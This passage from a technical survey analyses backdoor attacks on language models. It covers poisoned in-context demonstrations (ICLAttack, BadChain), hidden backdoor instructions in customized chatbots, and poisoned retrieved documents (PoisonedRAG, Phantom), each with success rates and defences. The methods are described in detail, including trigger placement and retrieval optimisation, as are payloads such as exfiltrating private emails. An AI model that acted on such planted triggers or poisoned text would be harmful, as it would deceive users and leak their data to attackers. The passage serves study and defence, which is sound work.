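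$$p(y \mid q \oplus t) \approx w\, p_{\text{task}}(y \mid q) + (1-w)\, p_{\text{attack}}(y \mid t)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the real task. The attacker wants demonstrations that lower $w$ when the trigger is present and leave it near 1 otherwise.

The choice of demonstrations matters a great deal. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed each model 16 labelled film reviews and asked whether a further review was positive or negative. To poison a demonstration, they inserted a trigger and set the label to "positive". They tried three arrangements, with these attack success rates (ASR) for a trigger made of a meaningless word:

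| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 reviews of either kind, 8 of them poisoned | 17% | 11% |
| 16 negative reviews, 8 of them poisoned | 30% | 89% |
| 16 reviews of either kind, all poisoned | 55% | 71% |

Eight poisoned examples, all labeled positive, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 11% on GPT-4 when the reviews were a mix of positive and negative, and 89% when they were all negative. The likely reason is that about half of the poisoned reviews in the mixed set really were positive, so the trigger wasn't needed to explain their labels. When all the reviews were negative, every poisoned label contradicted the text, and only the trigger could explain it.

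If all 16 examples are poisoned, the prompt also fits the simpler rule that every review is positive. GPT-3.5 seems to have partly followed that rule, since its clean accuracy was 76%, compared with 92% in the first arrangement. GPT-4's clean accuracy stayed at 94%.

Subtler triggers worked less well. GPT-4's ASR reached 97% with the negative reviews when the trigger was a neutral sentence, but only 32% when it was a particular sentence structure and 35% when it was a biblical writing style.

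### Poisoned examples with correct labels

A careful reader of those demonstrations will notice scathing reviews labelled "positive". *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack, ICLAttack, that avoids such wrong labels. It targets the label "negative" and inserts a harmless-looking sentence into some of the reviews that really are negative, so every label remains correct. The model can then recognise a negative review by either its opinion or the inserted sentence, and after the attack it labels reviews containing the sentence "negative" even when the opinion is favourable.

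Zhao and colleagues used prompts of about 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of them poisoned. The tasks covered film reviews, offensive posts and news topics, and the models were open ones with 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. On the OPT models, a family from Meta, they report an average ASR of 95.0%. They counted only test inputs that did not already belong to the target class, a stricter measure than many papers use. When the query contained the trigger but the demonstrations were clean, the three smallest OPT models gave the target label in only 1 to 3% of cases, which shows that the poisoned demonstrations caused the effect.

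However, the attack's success depends on where the trigger is placed. On the 6.7B OPT model, the ASR was 99.8% with the trigger at the end of each text, 36.2% at the start and 19.8% at random positions. In *DecodingTrust*, by contrast, triggers at the start of a text worked best on both GPT models. An attacker would have to test different positions on the target model or a close copy.

All the models in the main tests date from 2023 or earlier. The team also tested GPT-4 on a summarising task and got an attack success rate of 92.7%, but they altered the sample answers and added a biased instruction, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on GPT-4 with correctly labelled examples.

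A second variant of ICLAttack changes the short phrase between a text and its label, without altering the text. Some of the negative examples get an unusual phrase, and the attacker's software wraps the user's query in the same phrase. Zhao and colleagues state that this attack works whether or not the user's input contains a trigger.

This variant is a backdoor only when something switches between the two phrases, for instance a script that uses the unusual one for a competitor's products. If the software always used the unusual phrase, every review would come out negative, and the first test would expose the fault. The reported clean accuracy of around 90% on film reviews makes sense only if the testers wrapped clean queries in the ordinary phrase. Because the trigger sits in the wrapper, the user doesn't see it, and the attacker has to control the software that handles each request.

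### A false step in the reasoning

Swapping labels works for classifying reviews but fails on problems that take several steps. When a model works out a sum in full, its steps strongly favor the right answer, and a few examples with unexplained wrong results don't outweigh them. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) overcomes this by supplying a reason for the wrong answer.

Their attack is aimed at chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes worked reasoning and the model imitates it. A normal demonstration consists of a question $q_k$, reasoning steps $x_k^{(1)}, \dots, x_k^{(M)}$ and an answer $a_k$. The attacker adds the trigger to the question, inserts one more step $x^*$ after the real ones, and changes the answer to match:

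$$[\,q_k,\; x_k^{(1)}, \dots, x_k^{(M)},\; a_k\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,q_k \oplus t,\; x_k^{(1)}, \dots, x_k^{(M)},\; x^*,\; \tilde{a}_k\,]$$

In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplies the correct result by 2.1. In multiple-choice tasks it changes the answer to the next letter, and in true-or-false tasks it reverses the answer. The model can reason normally up to the last step, so the attack can make use of its reasoning ability.

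Across six reasoning benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on Google's PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. The researchers ran the *DecodingTrust* attack on the same tasks as a baseline, with and without written reasoning, and its success rate never exceeded 18.3%.

Xiang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase. It usually described the phrase as a signal for an extra operation after BadChain's demonstrations, but its explanations gave the phrase no significant role when the demonstrations had wrong answers and no extra step. These explanations match the success rates, although a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence.

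The paper uses two measures of attack success. ASR measures how often the backdoor takes hold, essentially how often the inserted step appears in the response. ASRt counts only final answers that match the attacker's target, which for arithmetic means exactly 2.1 times the correct result. If a model makes a calculation error and then carries out the inserted step, the response counts toward ASR but not ASRt. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 2 with a phrase trigger had an ASR of 89.1% and an ASRt of 6.7%, while GPT-4 with a nonsense trigger had an ASR of 82.4% and an ASRt of 47.1%. The ASR figures are about right for an attacker who only wants wrong answers, but an attacker who wants a specific wrong answer will get it much less often.

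The choice of measure also affects the comparison with the baseline. The baseline's demonstrations contain no extra step, so a measure that depends on that step disadvantages the baseline. On ASRt, the baseline reached 42.4% for true-or-false questions on PaLM 2. But every ordinary mistake on such a question counts as the attacker's answer, and PaLM 2 got 39.4% of the clean questions wrong with the same poisoned prompt. On the other five benchmarks, the baseline's ASRt never exceeded 15.8%. BadChain's advantage is therefore real, although the 18.3% figure makes it look more clear-cut than it is.

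Self-consistency, which samples ten answers and takes the majority, normally improves accuracy, but it left the attack success rate unchanged or raised it in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. The poisoned prompt pushes every sample the same way, so the vote doesn't filter out its effect as it would an occasional error.

The trigger's position in the question can matter more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moving the trigger from the end of the question to the beginning cut GPT-4's ASR from 97.0% to 10.0%. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, the move made no difference. A scheme like Halden's, which relies on customers typing a slogan wherever they like, could fail on some tasks for this reason alone.

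### Defences for poisoned demonstrations

Methods that inspect a model's weights are useless here, because the weights are clean. A defender has to work on the text. Zhao and colleagues tried five defences against ICLAttack, with these average results for correctly labelled film reviews on five OPT models:

| Defence | How it works | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.3% | 91.7% |
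| ONION | Removes words that look out of place | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| Back-translation | Translates the input into German and back | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| SCPD | Rewrites the input in another sentence structure | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| Defensive demonstrations | Adds clean examples to the prompt | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Corrective instructions | Tells the model to disregard misleading cues | 94.4% | 90.1% |

ONION looks for single odd words, so it mostly misses fluent sentences. The averages hide large differences between models, though. ONION cut the attack success rate (ASR) on the 30B model from 85.2% to 44.7% but left three of the other four models at 99% or higher. SCPD lowered the average ASR most, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 12.6 points, which few operators would accept.

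Adding clean examples is the only method in the table that reduced the ASR without reducing accuracy. That fits the mixture formula, since more evidence for the real task should raise $w$. *ICLShield* develops this idea by selecting clean examples that the model labels correctly with high confidence and ones that resemble the poisoned demonstrations. The paper reports better results than other defences on open and closed models. It also claims to present the first defence against such attacks, although Xiang and colleagues had already tested two.

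This approach requires a stock of trustworthy examples, but an operator who has one could build the whole prompt from it and discard the suspicious demonstrations. Adding examples makes more sense for someone who has to use a prompt they can't edit.

Defenders can also check for triggers as requests come in. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes UniGuardian, which masks random words in the prompt and compares the outputs. If masking a few words changes the output sharply, those words probably included a trigger or an injected instruction. The method requires no retraining, but it runs the model several times per request and can catch a backdoor only when someone uses it.

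For BadChain, Xiang and colleagues tested two ways of scrambling the demonstrations. One shuffles the order of the reasoning steps. The other shuffles all the words across the steps, making the reasoning gibberish. They measured the attack success rate on GPT-4 and, separately, the accuracy with clean demonstrations scrambled the same way.

| Task | ASR: no defence | ASR: steps shuffled | ASR: words shuffled | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: steps shuffled | Accuracy: words shuffled |
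|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| Letter (joining last letters of words) | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |

On GSM8K, one defence leaves the trigger working more than a third of the time, and the other leaves the model getting nearly half the problems wrong. Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defence is effective, and this is true for arithmetic. But in their results on the two question-answering tasks, word shuffling almost eliminated the attack, with a loss of 3.8 points of accuracy. GPT-4 evidently gained little from the written reasoning in those demonstrations, so an operator in that position could probably leave it out.

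### Backdoors written as plain instructions

An attacker can also state the rule directly instead of relying on examples. *DecodingTrust* tested this by adding a sentence to the task description that named the trigger and the label it should produce. In the least effective arrangement of demonstrations, this raised GPT-4's attack success rate (ASR) from 11% to 100%, with clean accuracy at 95%. GPT-3.5's ASR rose from 17% to 35%.

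In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how a backdoor instruction could be hidden in a customized chatbot. OpenAI and other companies let people build their own version of a chatbot by describing in ordinary language what it should do. By early 2024, users had created over three million of these assistants on OpenAI's platform. Builders can publish an assistant without revealing its instructions, which protects their work but would also hide a backdoor.

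The researchers wrote backdoor instructions triggered by a word, a sentence structure or a topic. The topic trigger needs no change to the input, so people can set it off without the attacker's help. For example, a sentiment classifier could mark every article about world news as negative.

On six models, the word trigger worked every time on a spam-detection task. Results on other tasks varied by model. On Amazon product reviews, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label in at least 96.6% of cases, while Mixtral, an open model, did so in 29.3% of cases for one label, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In another test, the backdoor told the models to refuse to translate, and all six refused at least 99.5% of triggered requests. The researchers also added a refusal backdoor to the published prompt of a real writing assistant, but did not release the modified version. It refused 85% of triggered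 requests, and the quality of its other summaries hardly changed.

Results differ on whether instructions work better than poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues found attack success rates of 90 to 100% for instructions and 40 to 53% for poisoned demonstrations. Half of the test reviews already had the target label, so the demonstrations had almost no effect. But the prompt contained only four demonstrations, two of them poisoned. Zhao and colleagues used about a dozen and found the reverse on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model, with 96.8% for ICLAttack and 42.1% for an instruction. In the same comparison, a backdoor that another team had fine-tuned into the weights to work across different prompts reached 48.0%.

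The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. GPT-Neo is a base model, whereas Zhang and colleagues used chat models trained to follow instructions. Since nearly every deployed assistant now has that training, a written instruction looks like the more serious threat.

A backdoor instruction is also easier to find, if someone is allowed to read the prompt. Zhang and colleagues planted one in 198 real prompts and asked GPT-4 to judge each prompt as a whole. It caught 84.8% of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 25.3% of the clean ones. When GPT-4 checked the prompts sentence by sentence, it caught all the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean ones. GPT-3.5 also caught them all this way, with a false alarm rate of 5.8%. At that rate, a platform with three million assistants would still wrongly flag 174,000 of them.

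Later auditors do better on these attacks. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the instructions of Zhang and colleagues to GPT-5.4, which caught every one and raised no false alarms. It missed 20% of the prompts from BadChain and from DarkMind, an attack that places its rule in the model's reasoning. This figure is rough because they repeated each test only five times. They also show that attackers can get past an automated auditor much more often by revising their wording against it.

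Users of a published assistant can't run such an audit. Zhang and colleagues tried putting a request to ignore the special instruction before each input. This lowered the attack success rate in most cases, but for the word trigger on GPT-3.5 the rate fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

### Why not just rewrite the prompt?

Someone who can edit the shop's prompt could write "always recommend Halden" or make the assistant lie to everyone, so it isn't obvious why he would add a trigger.

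In some published scenarios, the attacker would gain little from a backdoor. The main description of ICLAttack assumes that the attacker has access to the model's entire deployment, so he can use ordinary software to return any answer he likes. Xiang and colleagues mention an attacker who intercepts a user's prompt on its way to the model. If he can intercept every prompt, he can rewrite the question each time instead of planting a backdoor.

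A trigger becomes useful when the attacker writes the prompt once and somebody else runs it. Xiang and colleagues point to people who sell prompt-writing services online. A shop that buys a prompt will test it first and reject it if the assistant recommends Halden to everyone. If the assistant recommends Halden only when the trigger appears, the prompt will pass. The same applies to shared prompt collections and chat templates, which people copy because they seem to work.

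Attackers who publish custom assistants on OpenAI's platform have another reason to put a backdoor in the instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, an assistant's builder can't see what users type. The attacker therefore can't step in by hand when an interesting target appears, and any reaction to particular inputs has to be in the instructions from the start.

Zhao and colleagues describe the most convincing scenario in an appendix. A company uses a third-party spam filter that relies on demonstrations in its prompt, and the supplier wants to get his own spam through. The company would quickly replace a filter that let everything through, so he plants a backdoor that passes only spam containing a trigger. Because he writes those messages himself, he doesn't depend on anyone else to use the trigger, and he knows exactly where to put it.

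So the objection holds against attacks that assume live control of the system, but not against those in which the attacker passes a prompt to someone else. Even then, a buyer who can read the prompt has a decent chance of spotting the poisoned text. None of these papers documents a case outside the laboratory.

### Are stronger models more exposed?

*DecodingTrust*, BadChain and the work on instruction backdoors all suggest that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they are better at following patterns and instructions, including the attacker's. GPT-4 had the highest attack success rates in most of these experiments. If the pattern holds, today's models should be more vulnerable than the ones tested in the original papers.

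The older evidence for the claim is mixed. In BadChain's tests, PaLM 2 was a weaker reasoner than GPT-3.5, with an average accuracy of about 62% against about 73% under standard prompting and no attack, but it had a slightly higher ASR. ICLAttack's ASR on film reviews fell as the Falcon models got larger, from 96.2% for the 7B model to 93.5% for 40B and 86.6% for 180B. Some weak models also resist only because they fail at the task. When Zhang and colleagues placed their instruction inside a prompt of 1,084 words, Llama 2 gave the attacker's label 48.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce, while GPT-4 still followed the instruction every time.

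Two papers from 2025 support the claim that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable. *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, retested BadChain on Llama models and again found this pattern. *DarkMind* provides the closest test on reasoning models. On commonsense questions, its instruction backdoor produced the attacker's answer 72.0% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 68.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 30.4% on Llama 3 and 26.0% on GPT-3.5. Without the attack, o1 was only about 10 points more accurate than GPT-3.5, so general ability can't account for the 46-point gap between their attack success rates.

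*DarkMind* also tested BadChain on GPT-4o, with an everyday word as the trigger and "false" as the target answer to true-or-false questions. It reports a success rate of 52% for BadChain and 93% for its own method. If about half of the correct answers were "false" anyway, BadChain had almost no effect. *BadChain* had recommended triggers unrelated to the context, unlike the common word used in this test.

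By contrast, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found reasoning models slightly less vulnerable. Across 35 kinds of prompt attack, the average ASR was 42.5% for reasoning models and 45.5% for comparable models without reasoning. But the gap is small, and these were general prompt attacks, not backdoors.

Chen and colleagues tested instruction backdoors for coding assistants on four 2026 models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet and Mistral Large. They report success rates of up to 94.5% when the task was writing code comments and up to 88.7% when it was writing code. This is good evidence that instruction backdoors still work, though the study was designed to compare attacks rather than strong and weak models. A literature search found no study that tried poisoned demonstrations on a 2026 reasoning model and a weaker model under the same conditions.

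Attackers may also have fewer opportunities to poison demonstrations than they did in 2023. Reasoning models work through problems step by step without needing worked examples, so many prompts no longer contain the demonstrations that BadChain poisons. Almost every deployed assistant still has written instructions, which can also carry a backdoor.

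## Backdoors carried by retrieved documents

An attacker who can't change the training data or the prompt can often still publish something, such as a product review that a shop's AI assistant might retrieve. After posting it, the attacker no longer controls how the retriever ranks it against the rest of the collection or which other documents the model receives with it.

### Two conditions for a planted document

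Once the attacker adds a document $d^*$ to the collection $D$, the retriever picks its top $k$ from the enlarged collection:

$$R(q, D \cup \{d^*\}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\,\{\sigma(E(q), E(d)) : d \in D \cup \{d^*\}\}$$

Zou and colleagues, who designed PoisonedRAG, split the attacker's task into two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the planted document must be among the top $k$. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the payload $p$ when it is the only context:

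$$d^* \in R(q, D \cup \{d^*\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(\theta, d^*, q) = p$$

A poisoned document that on its own makes the model give the attacker's answer could still fail when retrieved with several clean ones, so the generation condition is only an approximation.

Text that meets one of the two conditions may fail the other. A copy of the question would rank very high but wouldn't suggest any answer, while a well-written false report might suggest the answer but rank too low to reach the model. PoisonedRAG uses a separate piece of text for each condition and joins them, $d^* = s \oplus i$. A language model writes $i$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, and tries again if a test shows that the passage doesn't produce that answer. One to three attempts were enough on average. The other piece, $s$, raises the similarity score. With white-box access to the retriever,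 the attacker can calculate which word changes raise the score most. In the black-box setting, the attacker uses the target question as $s$.

The main test used Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, with a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 target questions, and the retriever returned five texts per question to Google's PaLM 2. The black-box attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. They also tried texts that neglect one of the conditions:

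| Planted text | Share of the five places it filled | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Characters optimised to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the answer | 73% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

Both conditions matter. The table also shows that the setup strongly favors the attacker. PoisonedRAG's texts filled 96% of the places, so for at least four questions in five the model read only the attacker's texts, and it is not surprising that it gave the attacker's answer.

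One of the defences Zou and colleagues tested uses GPT-4 to reword the user's question before the search, because the planted texts copy or imitate its original wording. This cut the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO, a benchmark built from Bing searches. The attack still usually worked because these retrievers mostly compare meanings, and rewording a question doesn't change its meaning.

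The perplexity defence looks for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In Zou and colleagues' test, the perplexities of planted and clean texts overlapped so much that a threshold low enough to catch most of the poison also flagged a large share of the clean documents. That makes sense for the black-box texts, which consist of a normal question and a fluent passage. However, Zou and colleagues name a tokeniser as the source of their perplexity scores, and a tokeniser splits text into tokens without assigning probabilities to them. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) used the language model GPT-2 instead and reported a perplexity of about 55 for the black-box texts and 373 for the white-box ones. A perplexity filter may therefore work better against the white-box attack than the original test suggests.

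### Why PoisonedRAG isn't a backdoor

PoisonedRAG shares some features with a backdoor. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and most users never notice it. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the system retrieved poisoned texts from the black-box attack for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

Like the Halden reviews aimed at the small-kitchen question, this attack has no trigger. The paraphrasing test suggests that even the exact wording of the question doesn't act as one, since the attack mostly still worked when the question was reworded. The attacker also needs new texts for each question he targets.

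### Phantom adds a trigger

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, turned document poisoning into a real backdoor with a single planted passage. The retriever should return the passage whenever the trigger $t$ is in the query, whatever the rest of the query says, and never otherwise:

$$d^* \in R(q \oplus t,\, D \cup \{d^*\}) \quad \text{while} \quad d^* \notin R(q,\, D \cup \{d^*\})$$

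This is much harder than PoisonedRAG's task, because the attacker can't copy a question he doesn't know. Repeating the trigger doesn't help, because the retriever's vector reflects the meaning of the whole question and the trigger is only one word of it. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried repetition with three triggers, the passage never reached the top five.

They instead took a set of ordinary questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$, made a copy of each with the trigger added, and searched for a passage that minimises

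$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\sigma\big(E(d^*), E(q_j)\big) - \sigma\big(E(d^*), E(q_j \oplus t)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is low when the passage resembles questions with the trigger but not those without it. The search replaces one token at a time and uses the retriever's gradients to choose each replacement, so it requires white-box access. It also needs enough tokens to adjust. The retriever missed the passage for 82.3% of triggered questions when the search could adjust 32 tokens, but for only 4% when it could adjust 128.

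Some triggers can't work at all. Let $v$ be the passage's vector and $s(q)$ the score of the lowest-ranked document that the retriever returns for $q$. If the retriever scores by dot product, a suitable passage exists only if some $v$ satisfies

$$E(q \oplus t) \cdot v > s(q \oplus t) \quad \text{and} \quad E(q) \cdot v < s(q)$$

for all the questions at once. The trigger therefore has to push every question's vector far enough in a common direction. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words as triggers, and only about half of them worked more than once. The Halden agent might find that the retriever hardly reacts to his slogan, and he can't retrain it.

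Phantom's passage has to work for any question, so it carries a command for the model rather than a false answer to a particular question. This makes it a prompt injection as well as a backdoor. Some models don't follow the command reliably, and for those the attacker adds a second string of optimised tokens. Calculating that string requires white-box access to the language model too.

The paper covers five attacker goals: refusing to answer, expressing a hostile opinion, harming the user with insults or threats, copying out the retrieved documents, and using a tool to email them to the attacker. The triggers were mostly names of brands and celebrities. The team tested each trigger on 25 real questions that contained it, with three random seeds. The main tests used Contriever, a public retriever, which returned five passages from the more than eight million in MS MARCO.

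| Goal | Model | ASR | Same result without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Four open models (2B to 8B) | 66.7–100% | 6.7–57.3% |
| Hostile opinion of the named brand or person | The same four | 80.0–96.0% | 0% |
| Insult the user | Vicuna-7B | 52.0% | Not reported |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 28.0% | Not reported |
| Email the retrieved text | Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | Not reported |

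The refusal results overstate the attack's effect, because these models often refused without it. For one music service, the attack raised the refusal rate of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, from 57.3% to 66.7%. For one phone brand, the retriever missed the passage for 9.3% of questions, but Gemma-2B refused 93.3% of them, so some of its refusals must have been unrelated to the attack.

The hostile opinions are stronger evidence, since none of the models produced them without the attack. Even so, an attack could count as successful when its effect was fairly mild. In some of the printed examples, Llama 3 says it hates the brand and then answers the question helpfully.

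A more serious gap is that Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often the retriever returns the passage for questions without the trigger. The loss function discourages this, but the paper doesn't show how well that works. It does report how often the retriever misses the passage when the trigger is present (0 to 10.7% in the refusal and opinion tests).

Attackers rarely know every component of a system, so the team also tried the refusal attack on closed models, using the same retriever. The ASR was 50.7 to 68.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.7 to 25.3% on GPT-4. They don't report how often these models refused the same questions without the attack. If GPT-4's rate was at all like that of the open models, ordinary refusals could account for much of its ASR.

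They also attacked a real product, Nvidia's Chat with RTX, which answers questions about the files on a user's own computer. An attacker could get a file onto that computer through a spam email, for example. The team optimised a passage for Contriever without knowing which retriever the program used, and planted one file. When the question contained the trigger, the program output a statement that it hated a games console in one experiment and the text of private emails in another. In the email experiment, the retriever did not select the file when a question lacked the trigger. The team tested only a handful of questions, so the results don't give a success rate, and the default collection of gaming articles was small. Keeping the retriever secret may also matter less than it seems, because Zou and colleagues name a publicly available model as the program's default.

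Tran and colleagues list several attacks related to Phantom. AgentPoison applies the same idea to an agent's memory, and TrojanRAG trains the trigger into the retriever itself. AIP doesn't require white-box access, but the attacker must supply a prompt template containing the trigger phrase as well as the planted documents. It therefore loses the main advantage of poisoning retrieved documents, which is that the attacker only has to get a document into the collection.

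### Ranking high and reading naturally

Optimising a text for a retriever tends to make it unreadable, because most of the token combinations that score well are nonsense. An attacker who wants readable text therefore has far fewer candidates to choose from. Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity above 8,000 for passages that an earlier attack had optimised for retrieval alone. Phantom builds its retrieval string with a similar method, and Chaudhari and colleagues don't test how easily a filter or a human reader would notice it.

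Zou and colleagues also tried a version of their white-box attack that replaces words only with synonyms. On MS MARCO, the planted texts filled 84% of the places in the retrieved results instead of 94%, and the ASR dropped from 90% to 84%. Finding the replacements also took more computing time.

RefineRAG starts with a complete, fluent passage that already leads a test model to the wrong answer, rather than joining two separate pieces of text. It then replaces individual words with others that fit the sentence, keeping the replacements that bring the passage closest to the target question according to a public retriever. It does not change the words that carry the false claim. The attacker needs no access to the victim's retriever if that retriever behaves enough like the public one.

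Wang and colleagues compared the result with older attacks on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Perplexity | Grammar errors per text | Repetition between texts | Share of places filled | ASR on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 55 | 2.21 | 0.28 | 94% | 54% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 373 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 95% | 59% |
| Prompt injection | 107 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 75% | 80% |
| RefineRAG | 118 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 89% | 90% |

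Wang and colleagues claim that RefineRAG has the lowest grammar-error and repetition rates of all the attacks. It does have the lowest grammar-error rate, but PoisonedRAG's white-box texts were slightly less repetitive. RefineRAG's perplexity is also twice that of PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to catch it. Whether RefineRAG is stealthier therefore depends on what the defender checks.

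Without the word swaps, the passages still filled 73% of the places and the ASR on Llama 2 was still 86%. A fluent passage about the right subject ranks fairly well by itself. On MS MARCO, going from 10 rounds of swaps to 15 raised the share of places from 70% to 74%, while the ASR fell from 83% to 81%. That drop is only two questions out of a hundred, but it is consistent with the idea that edits made to improve retrieval gradually weaken the message.

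RefineRAG has no trigger, so it is targeted corruption like PoisonedRAG. Each of its passages only has to resemble one known question, whereas a Phantom passage has to resemble every question that contains the trigger and none that don't. Natural text may not be able to do that for most triggers, and RefineRAG's experiments don't test whether it can.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

Attack success rates (ASRs) for the same attack can differ widely between laboratories. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 97% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna for black-box PoisonedRAG. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack on the same benchmark and models, they got 54% and 61%. Planted texts made up nearly the same share of the retrieved texts in both studies, so the gap must come from what happened after retrieval or from the scoring. Zou and colleagues counted any output that contained the target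 answer, while Wang and colleagues required a strict match and used different target questions and answers. The looser rule can count a response that mentions the false answer only to reject it, although a manual check by Zou and colleagues changed their two figures by only one or two points. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) raises the same issue for tests of defences, namely whether the system endorses the target string.

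Most of these experiments also assume that the attacker knows the user's question word for word. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of the question the attacker knows. The researchers used 623 questions from SciFact and NFCorpus, two collections of scientific and medical texts. They planted up to five documents per question and recorded whether any planted document reached the top ten. They didn't generate answers, so their results concern only the retrieval condition.

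When the planted documents contained the whole question, BGE-small, a small modern retriever, returned at least one of them every time. Adding a malicious instruction made little difference. Among SciFact questions with at least eight content words, planted documents containing just two of those words, chosen at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions. With four words, they did so for 89.5%. An attacker who can guess the subject and a few likely words may therefore not need to know the full question.

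Knowing only a trigger may not be enough to attack other systems. That test used a hybrid retriever, which combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings, on about 5,000 documents. Phantom's repeated triggers failed completely against a retriever that compares only meanings, on a collection more than a thousand times larger. Keyword matching generally gives extra weight to rare words, so a hybrid system might be easier to attack with a rare trigger, but neither team tested this.

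Hybrid retrieval, which combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings, stops attacks that aren't designed for it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that plants documents in pairs and optimises them for retrieval by meaning. The attack succeeded in 38% of 50 tests, and in none after the researchers added keyword matching. When they optimised the documents for both methods, the success rate rose to between 20% and 44%. The choice of document collection mattered even more, as the attack failed in every configuration on a general-knowledge collection, though with only 25 tests.

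Real systems often process documents in ways that the early experiments left out. Many split long documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Many also use a reranker, a second model that rereads the best candidates and reorders them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks degrade severely under chunking and reranking. It also presents an attack designed for such systems, which consistently outperformed the older ones. So an attack sometimes fails only because it was designed for a simpler system.

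Honest documents in the context can also reduce the influence of poisoned ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question instead of five, at most a tenth of them were poisoned, but PoisonedRAG still had an ASR of 41% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. In Phantom, raising $k$ from five passages to ten brought the planted passage into the context more often for all three triggers, but for two of them the ASR fell from about 90% to just over 70%. A larger $k$ also requires more computation for every answer, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

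Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard datasets and much worse on the expanded ones, probably because of the added texts' relevance rather than their number. Zou and colleagues still reached a 95% success rate with a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts. Added texts compete with the poisoned ones only if they are relevant enough to reach the top five results, so a few good texts about the right subject matter more than a million about other subjects.

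Fang and colleagues also found that more elaborate RAG designs remain vulnerable, including agents that search for themselves. This matches the earlier results of Zou and colleagues, who measured an ASR of 70 to 87% on two designs that assess the retrieved texts before relying on them, and 52 to 72% on a search agent. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that outperformed earlier ones in several practical settings. The defences tested did little against it.

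Not knowing the retriever is a much bigger obstacle for Phantom than for targeted corruption. Phantom passages optimised for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on a fine-tuned version of the same retriever, and never on two others, DPR and ANCE. RefineRAG passages, also optimised for Contriever, kept an ASR of about 82% on the fine-tuned version and 70% on ANCE. RefineRAG probably transfers better because any decent retriever ranks a fluent passage about the right subject highly, whereas Phantom's string of tokens exploits the peculiarities of one model. A backdoor that has to work for any question can't rely on the question's subject, as PoisonedRAG and RefineRAG do, so the attacker needs to know the retriever or be lucky enough that the passage works on it anyway.

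Attacks that use false evidence still work on newer language models. RefineRAG had an attack success rate of 92% on DeepSeek-V3 and 81% on Qwen3-Max, compared with 90% on the older Llama 2. *Semantic Chameleon* reports success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4, but these percentages are consistent with as few as 15 tests per model, so the exact ranking is unreliable. A model that hasn't learned the answer in training has no obvious way to tell a well-written false document from a true one.

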